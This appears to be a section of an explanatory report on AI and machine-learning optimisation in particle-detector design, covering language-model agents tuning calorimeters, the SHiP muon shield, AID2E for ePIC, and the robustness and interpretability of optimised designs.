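On the spectrometer, the smallest model, GPT-OSS-20B, did at least as well as GPT-5 and Gemini. It reached a momentum resolution of 4.0% at 10 GeV, compared with 3.5% for reinforcement learning. General knowledge of detectors seems most useful for finding a good starting layout. A conventional optimiser then improved most designs further by moving the layers or stations, but it needed 100 extra trials for each proposal.

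A much stronger model has since designed part of a calorimeter in full simulation. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Full Simulations*, used Claude Fable 5.1 to choose the width and front length of crystals and an offset in the direction they point. For each design, a conventional optimiser tuned the software that groups signals into clusters. The score was

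S = SNR / (C / $100 million)^0.35,

where SNR is a signal-to-noise ratio and C is the estimated cost. A calorimeter that costs twice as much must therefore have a 27% better signal-to-noise ratio to get the same score.

People fixed this formula, the permitted values and the number of trials before the search. In each round, a fresh copy of the model received only the instructions and the record of its own run. Three runs of 48 designs all ended with crystals 5 centimetres wide and front sections 10 centimetres long, matching the best design on the simulated grid. The runs ended with different offsets, but offsets between 5 and 15 centimetres gave indistinguishable results in the simulation.

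This is better evidence than GRACE's, because the agent could not change the score and Chung and colleagues compared its choices with a wider set of simulations. But the task was to tune three parameters, which Bayesian optimisation also does well. The study compares the agent with an exhaustive search but not with another efficient method. Even random trials might have done well. If good designs filled 5% of the grid, 48 random picks would include at least one 91% of the time.

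It is unclear how much a stronger model would improve GRACE. Hill and Ryoo chose Claude Sonnet for its cost and speed. They say that early trials with the more capable Claude Opus produced more robust plans and fewer geometry errors. Claude Fable 5.1 worked on a different problem under a much stricter procedure, so its success does not show how it would handle DarkSide-50 or ProtoDUNE-SP.

### The proposal for AI-native particle physics

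In February 2026 several hundred physicists asked for agents to take on a much larger role. Their paper, *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (Aarrestad, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2026), makes "Accelerated Experimental Design" the first of four grand challenges. Lukas Heinrich, who co-wrote the *Nature* review, contributed to the text, and three of the four people who wrote the crystal-calorimeter study are also authors.

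One proposal is for programs to optimise detectors, triggers (the systems that decide which collisions to record), particle beams and costs together. Surrogate models and differentiable simulations would supply gradients, while Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning would explore more widely. Language-model agents would coordinate the work by running simulations, managing the search and comparing alternatives across subsystems. This role is broader than proposing a new layer or material, but it depends less on the model's own ideas about detectors.

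The paper names several places to start. DUNE's second phase could optimise its beam, target and detectors together, and the future collider at CERN still needs decisions about detector geometry and technology. PIONEER, a small experiment on rare pion decays, could use agents to speed up its design cycle. The most ambitious case is a muon collider. Aarrestad and colleagues suggest it could become the first "AI-native" facility because much of its design is still open.

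They also want language models to draft technical design reports and help estimate costs, using engineering estimates and records from past projects. Better cost estimates would address a weakness of GRACE, which was not penalized for adding sensors. Robotic assembly and automated test stands would then feed measurements from real components back into the design.

Aarrestad and colleagues propose a US effort with the equivalent of at least 120 full-time staff to carry out all four challenges. They set numerical goals for running experiments, such as up to 50% less downtime and calibration ten times as fast. They set no comparable goal for detector design, such as a percentage improvement over a reference design at the same cost.

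## What experiments have done with the proposals, 2024 to 2026

SHiP is the clearest case of an experiment that has used machine learning on a component it intends to build. CERN approved the experiment in 2024, and SHiP's physicists have since settled the layout of the muon shield. The ePIC detector at the Electron-Ion Collider has its own optimisation framework, but there appears to be no public record of a design decision that cites it. Most of the other proposals were tests of a method, and apparently no collaboration has adopted any of them. The evolved neutrino antennas were still only computer models as of the group's January 2026 paper.

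### The shield that SHiP adopted

*The detector system of the SHiP/NA67 experiment at CERN* (Climescu, 2026) describes the shield as it stood in September. The shield is called the Tuned Return Yoke, after the iron that carries the magnetic field back around each magnet. Magnets at the front deflect the fastest muons, and the iron absorbs the slowest. For muons in between, the designers weakened the field in places. A last section with reversed polarity removes most of the muons still heading for the detector.

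The shield should let through only about 10⁵ muons per one-second burst. If they arrive at random times, about ten pairs per burst cross the detector within a nanosecond of each other. Only about one pair every two bursts arrives within 50 picoseconds, the resolution of SHiP's timing detector, and other checks have to reject those. The number of false pairs grows with the square of the flux, so a shield that lets through twice as many muons produces four times as many.

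Climescu calls the layout "essentially frozen". It differs considerably from the 2021 baseline, which had six warm (non-superconducting) magnets. According to *The SHiP experiment at the proposed CERN SPS Beam Dump Facility*, these magnets would have consisted of about 600 packs of steel sheet, the largest weighing 8 tonnes.

Several of the later changes began with decisions about other parts of the experiment. SHiP's physicists wanted a shorter shield because a decay volume closer to the target catches more decays. In 2022 Jacobsson explained that a shorter shield would let through somewhat more muons, and that the earlier limit on the muon rate came from the photographic emulsion in the neutrino detector. Emulsion records every charged particle that crosses it, so too many muons make it unreadable. The collaboration later planned to replace the emulsion with electronic sensors, which removed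 that limit.

In November 2024, Patel presented a hybrid shield to CERN's review committee in *Status Report from the Search for Hidden Particles (SHiP) experiment*. It began with a superconducting magnet of about 5 tesla, roughly 7 metres long, followed by three warm magnets. The physicists also planned to put the neutrino detector inside the shield, where it would take up about 8 metres along the beam but could use the shield's magnetic field to measure muons.

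The optimisation program found a good shield, but it still assumed that the field was uniform within each part of a magnet, and nobody could build magnets exactly like that. When the team calculated more realistic fields, preliminary tests suggested that significantly more muons might reach the detector.

*SHiP experiment at the SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2025) described the superconducting magnet as still under study, but the layout that Jacobsson (2026) showed in Beijing in January has a "warm muon shield". Lack of time may have been one reason, since Patel's schedule required construction to start in 2029 and the superconducting magnet, which needed about 125 kilometres of superconducting tape, was still in feasibility studies. By May, Santos Diaz (2026) listed about 925 tonnes of magnetic material in the yoke and 450 tonnes of non-magnetic inserts, which together weigh nearly as much as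 the 2021 shield.

Machine-learning work on the muon shield continued alongside these changes. *Optimizing the Ship's Muon Shield with Machine Learning* (Cattelan, Qasim and colleagues, 2025) combined Bayesian optimisation with local surrogates, calculated a new field map for each design, and considered warm and superconducting magnets. The paper also proposed using reinforcement learning to choose and arrange the magnets.

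In August 2026 the group announced the first complete optimisation with the full number of muons and all realistic constraints. In *SHiP's Muon Shield Optimization with Machine Learning*, Cattelan, Frisella and colleagues (2026) say that this resolved the shield design challenge. Their abstract gives no muon rate, no comparison with a shield designed by hand, and no statement that the frozen layout came from this search. Climescu does not name an optimisation method. The search and the frozen layout are probably connected, because co-author Massimiliano Ferro-Luzzi of CERN had presented the shield for the collaboration in January in *SHiP experiment challenges* (2026). But the published record does not show how much of the final layout came from the program.

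No test of an optimised shield magnet with real muons appears to have been published either. *Optimisation of the SHiP Beam Dump Facility with generative surrogate models*, a thesis, sets out requirements for a prototype. The complete shield will first be exposed to muons when the beam starts, which CERN expects by 2033. There is more time to change the detectors behind it. In June, Climescu (2026) wrote in *The SHiP/NA67 experiment at the ECN3 high-intensity beam facility* that the technical design reports were expected within about two years, with optimisation continuing until then.

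### 500 million muons in 88 seconds

The Zurich group made the August search possible by replacing all three slow parts of the calculation. A normalising flow generates the muons that leave the target, a neural network predicts the magnetic field, and a program on graphics processors tracks the muons through the shield. Cattelan and colleagues say this shortened the calculation from months to hours.

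Cattelan, Qasim and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra-Fast Muon Transport via Histogram Sampling on GPUs*, explain the third part. It relies on tables that Geant4 prepares once for each material:

1. Divide muon momenta from 0.18 to 400 GeV into 95 ranges, with narrower ranges at low momentum, where energy loss changes fastest.
2. For each range, simulate 5 million muons crossing 2 centimetres of the material.
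3. Record how much momentum each muon loses and how strong a sideways kick it gets, and store how often each combination occurs.

The fast program then moves a muon forward in steps of 2 centimetres. At each step it looks up the material, draws a loss and a kick at random from the right table, and bends the path according to the magnetic field. Muons do not affect one another, so a graphics processor can follow tens of thousands of them at once.

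| Method | Time for 500 million muons |
|---|---|
| Geant4 on one processor core (extrapolated) | 49 days |
| Geant4 on 1,024 processor threads | 3 hours 8 minutes |
| Tables on one graphics processor | 88 seconds |

Unlike a neural surrogate, this shortcut still follows each muon step by step, so it can handle a new arrangement of magnets without retraining, as long as the materials are the same.

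Cattelan and colleagues compared the program with Geant4 in a 10-metre block of iron and in a model of the SHiP shield, and the results agreed well. They did not compare it with measurements, and any error in Geant4's muon physics carries over into the program's tables. The program also leaves out muon decay and the secondary particles that muons produce.

Rare events matter especially in a shield that should stop all but about one muon in a million. A muon takes 1,250 steps to cross 25 metres, so a large change in momentum with a probability of one in 10 million per step would affect about one muon in 8,000. A table built from 5 million muons might not include such an event. The agreement with Geant4 for 500 million muons makes a large error of this kind unlikely for that shield, but a final design still needs its own check in Geant4.

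### AID2E and the ePIC detector

AID2E, a project funded by the US Department of Energy, uses AI to help design detectors for the Electron-Ion Collider (EIC). *AI-Assisted Detector Design for the EIC (AID(2)E)* (Diefenthaler, Fanelli and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a general framework for the collider's detectors. It searches for Pareto sets, mainly with multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, and offers NSGA-II, the evolutionary algorithm from the ECCE tracker study, as an alternative. PanDA, a system developed for the ATLAS experiment, distributes the simulations among computing centres.

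The team first tested the search on a mathematical problem with a known Pareto set. They counted the search as successful if its hypervolume came within 5% of the true value. With four goals and 50 or 100 parameters, it had not succeeded after 1,000 trial designs. Diefenthaler and colleagues consider the Bayesian method effective for up to four goals and suggest the evolutionary one for harder problems. A complete detector has many more than four goals, so for now people would still have to combine some of them or optimise the subsystems separately.

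By 2024 the project had worked on two parts of ePIC. One was the dual-radiator Cherenkov detector, the subject of the 2019 study. The program could vary seven parameters, which set the radius of the aerogel disk and the radius and position of both the mirror and the surface that holds the light sensors. The mirror had to stay close to the back wall, and the sensors had to stay inside their box. The two goals were to separate pions from kaons near the beam direction and to separate them at wider angles. The search converged after 150 designs, compared with about 1,100 in 2019.

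Some of the resulting designs outperformed the existing geometry in simulation. Diefenthaler and colleagues call these results preliminary and report that the existing geometry was already well optimised near the beam. They showed the results to the ePIC working group responsible for the detector.

The other part was B0, a set of trackers and a calorimeter close to the outgoing beam. The program could move four tracking disks, which sit in an uneven magnetic field. The goals were to measure momentum more precisely and to have more of the tracked particles reach the calorimeter.

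Diefenthaler and colleagues do not report that ePIC changed either detector as a result. In 2026, Figalli and colleagues credited the framework with enabling comparisons of technologies and designs, and *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* refers to its success. However, the framework could succeed as software without leading to changes in the detector. Working groups often record their decisions only in internal notes, so ePIC may have considered the results without citing them publicly.

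The stronger evidence of AI's influence is older. Fanelli and colleagues say that AI steered the design of the ECCE detector and informed the choice of basic technology. ePIC grew out of the ECCE proposal. *Artificial Intelligence for the Electron Ion Collider (AI4EIC)* (2023) reports that physicists were then moving the tracker optimisation to ePIC's software.

AID2E may be more useful for a possible second detector at the collider, because more of that detector's design is still undecided. Diefenthaler and colleagues also suggest using AID2E during construction, if a material becomes unavailable or the budget changes and a team has to revise a design quickly.

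### Why a winning design can lose when built

A physics model can be imperfect because it assumes uniform magnetic fields (as SHiP's does), uses uncertain nuclear reaction rates or simulates hadron showers poorly. The search tends to favour designs that score too well because of these flaws, as it does with errors in a surrogate.

Misalignment matters because real sensors are never exactly in their designed positions. In the one-metre tracker described earlier, the path of a 100 GeV particle bulges by 0.375 millimetres. If the middle sensor is 50 micrometres out of place, the momentum is wrong by 13%, about four times the error from the sensors' own precision. Physicists use recorded tracks to find and correct most such shifts, but some arrangements of sensors make this easier than others. A simulation that assumes perfect alignment does not account for this difference.

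Ageing is hard to simulate because it depends on materials and conditions over many years. SHiP surrounds its decay volume with 145,000 litres of liquid scintillator, which has to work for 15 years. The collaboration is testing the scintillator's stability with prototypes.

Cooling, cables and supports take up space and put material in the particles' path. Patel's superconducting magnet needed a 20-centimetre gap around the coil for insulation and its cold vessel. SHiP's engineers are still choosing among steel, aluminium and carbon fibre for the straw tracker's frames, which must support a large structure with as little material as possible. In another detector, the electronics limit how finely the designers can divide the busiest parts.

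Real project costs also vary in ways that a price per tonne doesn't reflect. SHiP plans to reuse silicon strips from the CMS tracker and is considering old calorimeter modules from LHCb. Climescu expects the modules to save a significant amount without reducing performance. An optimiser given only the prices of new parts would not account for the option of reusing old ones.

SHiP originally planned to keep its decay volume under vacuum, which gives neutrinos less to hit, but later decided to fill it with helium. Patel compared the expected neutrino background for the two options after basic selection and a veto on outside particles. With helium instead of a vacuum, it rose from 0.07 to 0.35 events for fully reconstructed decays and from 0.01 to 0.72 for partly reconstructed ones. A score based on background alone would have favored the vacuum and left out the practical reasons for choosing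 helium. A gas bag is cheaper than a steel vessel, easier to build and more flexible in shape, and the physicists expected stricter selection to remove much of the additional background.

A score for one component also leaves out how that component affects the rest of the experiment. Wasik and Ahdida (2026) found that changing the field and shape of SHiP's muon shield affects the neutrino background as well as the muons.

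A shift in conditions can reverse a ranking of designs. Suppose a team compares two sampling calorimeters, one with lead plates 1 millimetre thick and one with plates twice as thick. Both have a constant term of 0.5%. The stochastic term is 8.5%/√E for the thin plates and 12%/√E for the thick ones, in line with the rule given earlier. At 100 GeV, the thin plates give clearly better energy resolution.

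If plate thickness varies by 12 micrometres between modules, the signal changes by about 1.2% with thin plates and 0.6% with thick ones. Unless calibration corrects this variation, it adds in quadrature to the other terms.

| Resolution at 100 GeV | 1 mm plates | 2 mm plates |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly even plates | 0.99% | 1.30% |
| Thickness varies by 12 micrometres | 1.55% | 1.43% |

An optimiser that simulates only perfect plates would choose the design that performs worse in the real detector.

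### Choosing for the worst case

Physicists usually deal with this risk through stress tests, in which experts pick a few plausible problems and check that the proposed design can cope with them. Figalli and colleagues argue that such tests can miss unexpected combinations of problems. The tests also come after the search, so they can rule out a fragile design but do not help the program find a sturdier one.

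They propose distributionally robust optimisation instead. The team starts from P₀, the probabilities that the normal simulation assigns to different outcomes, and defines a set U of plausible alternatives. The program then looks for the design with the best average score under the least favourable alternative:

D* = argmax_D min_{P ∈ U} E_P[S(D)].

One way to define U is to include every distribution P within a distance ε of P₀. The distance comes from optimal transport and is roughly the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by how far it moves.

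In the calorimeter example, suppose the normal simulation assumes even plates, and the only alternative is a variation of 12 micrometres. Giving that alternative a probability of 60% corresponds to a distance of 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 micrometres. If ε is 7.2, the worst average resolution is 1.33% for the thin plates and 1.38% for the thick ones, so the thin plates are still better. If ε is 10.8, the alternative can have a probability of up to 90%. The worst averages are then 1.50% for the thin plates and 1.42% for the thick ones, so the thick plates are better.

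The choice of ε therefore determines the result. Too small a value leaves out real risks, while too large a value means the team gives up performance to protect against conditions that will probably never occur. Test-beam measurements and the record of earlier detectors could help set ε, but someone still has to judge how far the new detector might depart from the simulation.

Figalli and colleagues propose building this into reinforcement learning. The agent chooses an action, then an imagined opponent chooses the worst plausible conditions from the set. For ordinary random variation, they suggest having the agent learn the whole range of possible scores for a design instead of only the average, so it can avoid designs that usually do well but occasionally fail badly.

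They present all this as an outlook and do not demonstrate it on a detector. One obstacle is computation, because the program has to test each design under many conditions. Fast transport would help. At 88 seconds per test, checking one SHiP shield under 20 conditions would take about half an hour, plus the time to calculate any new magnetic fields.

The method also protects only against errors in the conditions that the set covers. It can't correct a score that leaves out an important goal. For example, no set of magnet errors would have made the SHiP program account for the neutrino detector that the physicists were going to put inside the shield.

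### Designs that nobody can explain

Some physicists welcome designs that people do not immediately understand, because such designs point to ideas that experts have overlooked. After an AI program proposed a new layout for the LIGO gravitational-wave observatory, Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum optics expert at the University of Toronto, told Quanta Magazine that thousands of people had thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years. He said anything new from the AI was therefore "something thousands of people failed to do".

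*AI's black box problem*, a July 2026 Physics World article by Malone, reports a related argument about AI in data analysis. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, thinks it is more important for others to be able to reproduce a result than to interpret the program behind it. Caterina Doglioni of the University of Manchester, who works on ATLAS, points to the large committees that check the experiment's work.

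Malone also writes that a lack of transparency can create unease in particle physics, where extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The physicists in the article were not discussing detector designs, but the concern is probably stronger there, because a team can rerun a faulty analysis on the same data, while a collaboration that builds the wrong detector may have to use it for decades. ePIC alone has an estimated budget of $300 million.

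Reproducing a design study is also a limited safeguard, because a second group can run the same simulation and get the same score even if the simulated physics is wrong. An explanation of why a design works helps because it identifies what the advantage depends on. If a shield works because muons of a certain momentum just miss a gap between magnets, engineers know they have to control the gap's position. Without that explanation, they don't know which of hundreds of tolerances matter most.

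For particle detectors, the disagreement is still mostly about future designs. Physicists can explain the lopsided neutrino antenna from the angles at which radio pulses arrive, and Climescu can say what each section of the SHiP shield does. The large gain in hadronic resolution in the Zurich group's calorimeter comes closest to an unexplained result, but it was obtained on a simplified test problem.

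A team that received a strange but promising design could keep only part of it. It could change one feature at a time to find out where the gain came from, repeat the simulation with different physics models, and build a small prototype. It could also make the design easier to correct later. SHiP, for example, chose a modular shield partly so that physicists can rearrange the return field if they need to.
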